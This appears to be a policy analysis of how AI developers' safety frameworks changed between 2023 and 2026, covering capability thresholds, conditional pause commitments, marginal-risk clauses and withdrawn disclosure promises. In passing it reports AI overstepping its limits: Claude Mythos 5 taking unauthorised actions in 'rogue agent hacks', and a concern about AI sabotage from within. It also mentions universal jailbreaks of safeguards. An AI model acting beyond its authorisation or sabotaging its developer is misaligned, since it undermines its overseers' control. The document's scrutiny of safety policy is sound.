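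In 2024, the South Korean technology company Naver aimed to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It dropped the sixfold trigger in version 2.0 of its framework, in July 2026. The practical loss is probably small. Naver had suggested that computing power could serve as an indicator, but performance has no natural unit, so a sixfold increase could mean many things. The trigger mainly protected against a sudden jump in performance between scheduled tests.

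Anthropic removed similar figures in version 2.0 of its policy. Version 1.0 had required a sixfold buffer in effective computing power, so that tests would give a warning while models were still well short of a dangerous ability. It had also required the company to use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its full abilities during tests. Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements to match a realistic attacker's effort and to estimate informally how further development would affect the results.

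Anthropic said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine exactly how large the buffer should be. In its review of the policy's first year, it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not produce confident predictions.

Anthropic had a better reason for removing its buffer than xAI had for removing a limit on a benchmark score. Nobody could measure the buffer, so it offered little protection, but the benchmark score is easy to calculate. Zhu found that xAI had published no account of any of its revisions, so it has not explained this change.

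Developers can set usable numerical thresholds when they choose to. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but the disagreement would be about something specific.

### Which insiders count as a threat

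In version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, the ASL-3 security standard did not cover "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning exceptionally skilled employees who work for a foreign government or under pressure from one. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to widen this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

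Eight days later, on 22 May, the company released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time. The company still promised to meet the standard before releasing such a model, but the standard was now easier to meet.

Anthropic gave two reasons. Its main concern at this level was that many people could get advice on biological or chemical weapons from a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets around a model's protections) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the overall risk. For the threshold on automated research, it was worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't involve stolen weights.

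The first reason is weaker than it looks because it depends on theft by insiders being very unlikely. An insider who steals the weights can post them online, and then anyone with the right hardware can run the model without safeguards. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but it could not recall the weights. The small number of employees capable of stealing them only partly supports the assumption that theft is very unlikely, since one employee would be enough.

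Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected soon after the release. Anthropic counted employees with access to systems that process model weights as sophisticated insiders, but Greenblatt pointed out that it did not explain which systems those were, so outsiders could not tell whether the exclusion covered a handful of people or a large share of the staff. Greenblatt also criticised the company for lowering the requirement just before it had to meet it.

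Anthropic called the revision minor, listed it in its changelog and published a redline. Engineers need access to do their jobs, so a company's own engineers are much harder to defend against than outside criminals, and the change may well have been correct as a judgement about security. But a company that discovers shortly before a release that it cannot or need not meet part of its standard has an obvious interest in concluding that the part is unnecessary. If Anthropic had made the same edit six months earlier, readers would have had more time to question its argument, and the timing would have given them less reason to doubt its motives.

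Anthropic had narrowed a security standard before, with less controversy. In version 2.0, it removed its commitment to protect the less capable ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training a new model on its answers. In keeping with the logic of an if-then policy, Anthropic argued that ASL-2 models did not yet have abilities dangerous enough to justify this protection.

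### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers help for people with basic scientific training, and its higher one covers novel weapons. In version 3.3 (May 2026), the company rewrote the higher threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, a model crossed the higher threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the current text, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic describes a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent graduates of top doctoral programmes. With the model, this team could design and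 deploy a weapon from start to finish. If it had only the AI models of 2023, it would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to do so.

The new threshold is much more specific, which makes it easier to design a test. Evaluators could check whether such a team performs as well with the model as it would with a leading specialist. The threshold is also harder to cross in one respect, because a model can significantly help a team without replacing a world expert, for example by speeding up routine laboratory work or finding errors in a design. thezvi raises this objection, accepting expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worrying about "looking only at that path".

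In another respect, Anthropic lowered the threshold. A model could now meet it by helping to make weapons with the potential for consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the old definition required the potential for far worse ones.

The overall effect depends on how AI models turn out to be useful. The new threshold will catch models that mainly offer expertise few people have, possibly sooner than the old one would, but it could miss models that mainly make existing experts faster.

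Crossing the threshold would also have fairly modest consequences. Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and give governments policy recommendations for detecting them. It has already built most of these protections, so it had less to gain from avoiding this threshold than from avoiding one that required entirely new protections.

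thezvi draws a broader conclusion from the revisions to both of Anthropic's thresholds, and no longer takes such documents literally. If a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, thezvi expects the developer to move the line or find a way around it. If a model is plainly dangerous but falls short of the line, thezvi expects the developer to treat it as having crossed. On this view, a threshold tells readers what a company is worried about, but doesn't reliably predict when it will act.

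### OpenAI and persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. Persuasion meant a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. A model reached the highest level, "Critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

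OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "Medium" or lower in every category with safeguards in place. It had rated several models, including GPT-4o and o1, as Medium for persuasion. If a model had scored one level higher, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before releasing it.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new criteria require a tracked risk to be, among other things, measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion by setting rules for its models' behaviour, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse such as covert influence campaigns.

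Persuasion fits these criteria badly. Propaganda usually works slowly, people can expose and answer it, and it is hard to prove that a given message caused deaths or financial losses. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a framework for sudden, enormous disasters is unsuited to a gradual social harm, and that it learns more from watching how people use its products than from a laboratory test of persuasive essays.

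Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that OpenAI's decision to downgrade deception looked like a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, argued that the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states.

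The critics have a good case on timing. OpenAI's old category required a test before release and could stop the release, while the replacement measures mostly work afterwards. Some persuasion is also difficult to undo. For example, investigators might not uncover a campaign that swings a close election until a month after people have voted.

They are less convincing if they mean that OpenAI stopped caring about manipulation altogether, because it kept rules against manipulation elsewhere. The company gave up its promise to measure how persuasive its models were and to hold back any that were too persuasive.

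OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal duties. The European Union's code of practice names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and Google DeepMind had added it to its own framework in September 2025. OpenAI still excludes manipulation from its criteria for catastrophic risk but manages it separately, so comparing only the two versions of the Preparedness Framework would give the false impression that the company had dropped the subject.

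### Anthropic and radiological and nuclear weapons

Until February 2026, Anthropic's weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 of its policy covers only chemical and biological weapons. GovAI notes that the new policy gives no reason for the change and suggests that Anthropic may have come to think radiological and nuclear risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also removed its mention of cyber operations, which it had listed as under active assessment but never made a formal category.

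Developers have sensible reasons to treat nuclear and radiological weapons differently from biological ones. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material with an ordinary explosive, is easier to make but would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic. Biological weapons are more worrying because an attacker may need little more than knowledge, skill and common laboratory equipment.

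Those arguments might justify a high threshold, or a finding that current models add little risk, but they don't explain why the company stopped mentioning the subject. When OpenAI faced the same question in April 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its main categories but kept them on a list of areas for further research, so readers can see that OpenAI has considered them and may return to them.

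Anthropic's practice may be better than its written policy suggests. In August 2025, it announced that it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. But its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer requires such a classifier, or any test of what a model knows about nuclear weapons, so Anthropic could drop either without breaking the policy.

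The omission of cyberattacks has drawn more criticism as models have become better at hacking. thezvi called it odd that Anthropic's August Risk Report left cyberattacks out of its main threats, but acknowledged the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic leaves room for such choices in its policy, where it explains that it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

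## Pause and release conditions that became conditional

A capability threshold matters only if crossing it requires the developer to act. The most demanding requirement is to hold back the model, or not train more capable ones, until the required safeguards are ready. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted firm rules of this kind in 2023 and later attached conditions to them.

An unconditional limit applies whatever other companies do. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can help people build biological weapons until certain filters are in place. A limit conditional on rivals applies only while competitors behave in a specified way, such as not offering a similar model without filters. A discretionary limit lets the developer decide at the time, as when a company says it may delay a release if the risk seems too high.

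An unconditional limit is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they only need to know what the model can do and which safeguards it has. To check a limit that depends on rivals, they also need to know how well rivals protect their models, which is mostly secret. If the limit is left to the developer's discretion, they can check almost nothing.

Even an unconditional limit does little if the safeguards it requires are trivial. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" made its limit more discretionary.

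### Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them but could not yet follow the corresponding safety procedures. It later summarized the policy as a promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

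The original promise had one exception, which GovAI calls an escape clause. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to prevent it. Weaker safeguards at a competitor would not have been enough to meet this condition, so the promise was close to unconditional.

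In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic added a step before a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to provide the "same level of assurance" as the missing safeguards but could be faster or simpler to set up. Anthropic's examples included blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a less capable model for dangerous subjects, and keeping the weights on an isolated network.

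If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

Interim measures are a reasonable idea, because an isolated network might protect a model's weights as well as a full security programme would. Anthropic had not lowered its written standard, but two of its own officers now decided whether a substitute measure was equivalent, and withdrawing a model became a last resort.

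Anthropic also broadened the escape clause in version 2.0. The company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protection. The clause no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or a catastrophe to be imminent. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

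Sixteen months before version 3.0, Anthropic's limit had therefore already become conditional on its rivals' conduct. The condition was in a footnote, though, and many readers still thought the limit was binding. In GovAI's view, Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

### What changed in version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the statement that it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the company's safety policy, said the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

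Anthropic now divides its safeguards into those it will maintain whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI lists these unilateral commitments for models that reach a threshold:

- **Chemical and biological weapons:** Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections.
- **High-stakes sabotage:** It will describe what its models can do and how it monitors them.
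- **Automated AI research:** It will pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

The commitment on automated research is weaker than it sounds, because the Roadmap isn't binding and Anthropic is free to miss the goals it has promised to pursue. GovAI considers the unilateral commitments relatively modest and says it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet them.

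Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. At certain thresholds, the company thinks a developer should provide a "strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to "strive to advance" the recommendations but does not promise to follow them on its own.

One of the recommendations is Security Level 4, from a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. A company at this level could protect its model weights from theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic's old policy called this the ASL-4 security standard and said the company itself would meet it. In Zhu's terms, this change is a relocation. Anthropic no longer promises to reach the standard unless its competitors do or it has a clear lead.

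To explain why some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, Anthropic quoted RAND's view that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic could have reached Level 4, the level it moved.

Version 3.0 also reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows how well competitors protect their models, because the default is then to keep the safeguards Anthropic started with, which are now the weaker ones.

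The exception for a clear lead follows from Anthropic's main objection to pausing while others continue, which is that it would let a less careful company take the lead. That objection doesn't apply if no competitor is close behind. But Anthropic's promises to delay development cover only "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, this meant models able to do, or greatly speed up, the work of whole elite research groups in fields where rapid advances could endanger international security.

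The exception may also rarely apply. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces an extract from Dario Amodei's November essay, in which he wrote that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic would seldom have a clear lead unless a few months counts as one.

Version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard Anthropic already had in place. It kept the ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the anonymous channel for reporting violations. Anthropic also promised that if it had strong evidence that a competitor was using more effective safeguards, it would make a significant effort to match them, as long as it could do so at a similar cost. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk (the risk a model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose) when deciding to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit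 Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

Anthropic gave up its promise to stop if its future safeguards were not good enough. That promise would have mattered more as its models became more dangerous.

### Rival clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its limits conditional on rivals in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company recognises that another developer might build or release a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards for that type of risk, but only under three conditions:

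- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

This clause is tighter than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a competitor was about to cross a threshold, but OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor has done so. OpenAI also has to announce the change, which gives critics a chance to object. The first condition is the weak point because OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

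OpenAI also takes competitors into account when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. It could accept weaker safeguards at this stage because a similar model was already available, without making a formal adjustment, and the three conditions would not clearly apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might still find out.

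Google DeepMind included a looser provision in version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they do much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The reasoning is about marginal risk: Google DeepMind prevents little harm by defending its own model if thieves can steal an equally capable one from a poorly defended company. But unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not commit to confirming what a competitor had done, announcing a change or staying more protective than the competitor. Its provision leaves so much to the company's judgement that it is close to a discretionary limit.

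### How marginal-risk clauses can add up

A marginal-risk clause can be sensible for one company but lead to a bad result when every company has one. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1% a year, and three companies have each promised not to release a model that would push it above 2%. They then replace these promises with marginal-risk clauses that let each release any model that adds no more than one percentage point to the existing risk. If each company releases one model that adds a full point, the risk rises to 4% a year, even though all three have followed their own rules.

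| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Within the marginal-risk clause? | Within the old 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 1% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Company B's model | 2% | 3% | Yes | No |
| Company C's model | 3% | 4% | Yes | No |
| Company A's next model | 4% | 5% | Yes | No |

Each release raises the baseline for the next one, so it loosens every other company's limit on total risk. After *n* releases, the risk could reach (1 + *n*)% without any company breaking its rule.

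The example assumes that every new model adds a full percentage point. If B's model only let attackers do what they could already do with A's, it might add almost nothing. Withholding it would then protect few people, and the clause would work as intended. The problem arises when each model is somewhat more capable than the last, as is usually the case.

Companies could stop the increase by measuring added risk from a fixed date. If B had to compare the total risk with its level before A's release, B's model would bring the rise to two percentage points, and B would have to wait or add safeguards. A shared limit on total risk would also work, but it would require adding up the risk from every company's models, and no developer has all the information needed to do that.

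OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its competitor limits how far it can weaken its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 80%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 81%, provided it met the other conditions, but not to 79%. If every company followed the same rule, the least protective one could never use the clause, because no competitor would be below it, and the industry's minimum would stay at 80%.

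However, all the other companies could drop to just above that minimum, so one careless developer could lower the standard for everyone. A newcomer that blocked only half of dangerous requests would lower it again. Rules that each company writes for itself cannot prevent this, because the newcomer might not have adopted any.

### Astra under two versions of OpenAI's framework

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test so far of OpenAI's revised limits. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI found that the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks and introduced new safety practices. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time it had put any model at that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*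 (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working attacks on them.

OpenAI released Astra within days. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that the company had paused the model about a month earlier because it triggered safety protocols.

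OpenAI's original framework would not necessarily have prohibited the release. The Beta version's limit was "Medium", two levels below Critical, but OpenAI (2023) applied that limit to a model's score after safeguards. A model that was Critical without safeguards could still qualify for release if filters and other measures brought its score down to Medium.

| Question | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
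|---|---|---|
| What makes a model Critical for cybersecurity? | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Finding and exploiting such flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same ability to carry out novel attacks |
| When may OpenAI continue development? | When safeguards bring the model's score down to High or below | After it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; these must sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
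| When may OpenAI release the model? | When safeguards bring the score down to Medium or below | When it judges that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Do rivals' models affect the limit? | No rival clause | Yes, through the baseline risk and the adjustment clause |

Astra might not have counted as Critical under the Beta. OpenAI described it as able to attack many well-protected systems, which matches the 2025 definition but falls well short of the Beta's "all software projects". Astra could still have been Critical under the Beta if it could plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal. Otherwise it would probably have been High, a level that included developing high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help. In this respect, OpenAI made its framework stricter in 2025, because a less capable model can now reach Critical.

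The 2025 version is also stricter on development in one way, because OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. The Beta let OpenAI continue making a model more capable if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. The pause that Fadilpašić reported, followed by the September announcement of stronger safeguards, is consistent with the 2025 rule. But OpenAI writes the Critical standard itself, so it controls when the halt ends.

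The Beta was firmer about release. OpenAI would have had to repeat its tests with the safeguards on, look for the "worst known case", and show that the model scored no higher than Medium. A Medium model could make skilled attackers more productive, for example by more than halving the time they spent on key tasks, but it could not attack hardened targets by itself. If testers knew of a jailbreak that restored Astra's full abilities, the model should have failed.

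The Beta would still have given OpenAI some leeway, because it recognised that limiting access to trusted users could count as a safeguard. Astra might have met the Beta's requirements that way. The 2025 version only requires OpenAI to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It sets no level that a score must fall to, so readers can dispute the judgement but cannot check it against a fixed limit.

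OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Zhu's records, which run to September 2026, show no new version after April 2025. This was not a clear breach, because OpenAI had not promised an update. But when its most dangerous model to date arrived, the framework still only required OpenAI to halt until it had specified the right safeguards. The company discussed those safeguards in its announcement instead.

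Nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that it used the rival clause to release Astra, and the company called for stronger safeguards. The case shows how OpenAI moved from a fixed score to its own judgement, but not what it would do if a competitor released a similar model first.

### Pausing without a promise to pause

The measures that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. News reports blurred the pause on general releases with a separate delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presented the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but the passages that Johnson and StanislavKrym quote from Amodei's essay describe three different measures:

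- **General release:** Anthropic had "recently paused" the release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei gave no end date.
- **Internal use:** It had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- **Training:** It had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

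ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. His reason for the release pause was that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.

Anthropic held back its models because it found its safeguards inadequate, a reason that closely resembles the condition in its old pause commitment. But it did so at its own discretion, since its policy no longer contained a general promise to pause when safeguards fell short.

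Anthropic had also paused earlier in the year. In mid-August, it said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

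These pauses are evidence that a company may stop without having promised to. GovAI had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause even while the commitment was in force, but the company paused more than once after dropping it. Someone who had only read version 3.0 would probably have expected less restraint.

But a promise to pause matters most when a company would rather continue. Anthropic's leaders wanted to slow down in November, so the pauses don't show that the commitment was useless. GovAI argues that the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. If Anthropic's leaders decide next year that waiting is too expensive, they can resume without breaking a public promise.

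Weaker competition may also have made this pause easier. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Chinese developers were falling behind and noted that OpenAI had also had to slow down that autumn. If so, Anthropic's conduct still depended on its rivals, much as its policy does. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he makes this promise in an essay, not in the company's safety framework.

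Outsiders also have trouble judging how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the company had finished the initial training of some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone would probably blow the whistle. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture may be able to tell, because they now have what Anthropic calls "employee-like access".

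It would be harder to judge whether Anthropic had ended the release pause too early. Amodei said the classifiers had fallen short of the standard that more capable models require, but when he announced the pause he gave no figure for how many dangerous requests they would have to catch.

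## Withdrawn promises to notify, publish and consult

Some commitments in a safety framework are owed to outsiders. A developer may promise to tell a government when a model becomes dangerous, publish its test results, let outside evaluators examine a model, or ask independent experts for advice. If it withdraws one of these promises, the model may be as safe as before, but people outside the company know less about it or have less chance to influence the company's decisions. They may also find it harder to notice other changes, such as weakened filters that outside testers could have detected if the company still gave them access.

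The four kinds of promise let outsiders do different things. A government that gets advance notice can prepare or object. Anyone can check published results, but only against the evidence the company chose to release. Evaluators with access can produce their own evidence. Experts the company consults may change a decision, though the company can ignore them.

Zhu counted 480 material changes across twelve pairs of versions. Of these, 20 were to third-party involvement (outside evaluation, government access and audits) and 47 were to disclosure, or 14% combined. These counts include new and strengthened promises as well as withdrawn ones, so they don't measure how much outsiders lost. Third-party involvement had the fewest changes of Zhu's nine categories, perhaps only because developers had promised outsiders little to begin with.

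### Access for outside testers

In the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" to deepen the testing of its most advanced models. In version 2, from April 2025, it promised to work with third parties to evaluate a model only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

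Zhu first coded the old promise as removed, then changed the code to weakened after all three repeat runs matched the promise to the new clause. "Weakened" seems right, because a release with no outside access would have been hard to reconcile with the Beta, but under version 2 OpenAI can decide that no deeper testing is needed. The new clause also doesn't mention governments, although a government institute could be one of the third parties. OpenAI didn't mention the change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

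The old promise was also vague. OpenAI hadn't specified who would get access, how early, or to what, so it might have been able to keep the promise by giving one institute a few days with a finished model.

OpenAI had also promised in the Beta that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. The rules on outside participation in version 2 include no such audit. They provide for third-party evaluations of models and stress tests of safeguards, both at OpenAI's discretion. Such evaluations are useful for finding out what a model can do, but an audit checks whether the company has reported its own results accurately. The promise of audits was never very firm, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could decide how often they took place.

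OpenAI promised to publish more in the same revision that weakened its commitment to outside testing. In the Beta, it had promised to make its reports and decisions visible to the board and within the company. For major releases, it now commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead. For models beyond the High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards.

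xAI changed a similar promise between February and August 2025, when it replaced its commitment to external red-team testing of its safeguards. Zhu traces the old promise to a surviving one that is weaker in who must act, so xAI did not drop the subject altogether. Employees can run many of the same attacks as outsiders, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. Zhu also records a separate disclosure commitment about what xAI "may also provide", which leaves the disclosure optional.

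xAI made a smaller edit on 22 August, two days after publishing its August text. The text had named several organisations that xAI worked with to identify the topics its biological-weapons filters should cover. One was "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute. xAI replaced the file with a copy that omitted AISI but kept the same version label. Zhu found no other difference between the two files and coded the edit as not material.

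That coding is reasonable, because xAI was describing past work, not making a promise. It may have been correcting a mistake. But naming a government institute gave the filters some credibility, and a reader who downloaded the first file would still believe the institute had helped design them.

### Anthropic before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's promises to outsiders changed most in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. The table compares what Anthropic promised in version 2.2, the last version before the rewrite, with what it promises in version 3.4.

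| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government notice | Will "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protections than ASL-2 | No such promise | Dropped |
| Breaches of the policy | Will periodically publish information on internal reports of possible breaches | "May" give public notice of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk | Softened |
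| Expert advice | Will seek outside experts' input when developing and conducting its assessments | Will "usually" seek outside feedback on its Risk Reports | Softened |
| Compliance review | Will commission a third-party review about once a year | The same | Kept |
| Risk assessments | Will publish summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards when it deploys a model | Will publish Risk Reports every three to six months, with some updates in between | Replaced, mostly with more |

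None of the eight procedural commitments in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy was to notify a government. Anthropic added that promise later and had removed it from its governance commitments by version 3.0. The closest commitment in version 3.4 applies to models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats, but it doesn't promise to tell them that a model has crossed the threshold.

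The notice clause was probably of little further use by the time Anthropic dropped it. It covered any model that needed more than ASL-2 protections, and Anthropic had been applying the higher ASL-3 standard since May 2025, so the government would have learned little from another notice. But Anthropic could have tied the clause to its next threshold instead. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. An updated clause would also require it to inform a government agency.

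None of the changes at Google DeepMind that Zhu quotes concerns notifying a government, though those quotations are only a selection.

Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier promise to consult governments, but outsiders paid less attention to that change. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, but only "in consultation with governmental authorities", and it would make its case publicly as far as possible. Under the broader clause on competitors in version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards without first consulting officials, though it would press the US government to regulate.

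Anthropic also dropped a promise to share information with other AI developers. In version 1.0, it committed to a process for doing so once it deployed ASL-3 models, covering red-teaming results, national security threats and the risk of models replicating on their own, within security and legal limits. By version 2.2, the seven criteria in its ASL-3 deployment standard did not include this process. In October 2024, Anthropic had instead described a process for sharing threat intelligence with "relevant partners", in a set of plans it called non-binding.

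Anthropic never had to keep this promise, which it withdrew before first applying the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. The promise could have been valuable, because a technique for getting around one model's safeguards may also work on another company's model.

The new wording on expert advice is harder to judge. Zhu's ladder of strength ranks verbs, so it doesn't distinguish "will usually" from "will", but a company that usually consults experts can skip them in the case that matters most. On the other hand, Anthropic may now hear from experts at a better time. Under version 2.2, it sought feedback mainly to improve its future methods, although it would "likely" ask before making high-stakes decisions. Under version 3.0, it sends any available outside feedback to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve a Risk Report.

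OpenAI commits less firmly to seeking expert advice. Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence before it, and considers any such opinion as part of its review.

### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has generally promised to publish more over time. In version 1.0, it promised to share evaluation results "where possible" after releasing a model, sometimes with a delay. Its later Risk Reports must also explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Over the same period, however, it withdrew or narrowed several specific promises.

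The clearest loss is the commitment to publish information about breaches. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would periodically release information about possible breaches and other difficulties in carrying out the policy. Readers knew about the late evaluation in 2024, for instance, because Anthropic disclosed it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must tell its board about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. Its Risk Reports must cover missed Roadmap goals and departures from the safeguards it described earlier, which would reveal some breaches but not, say, a skipped procedure. The yearly compliance review might find such a lapse, but Anthropic has not promised in either version to publish the review's findings.

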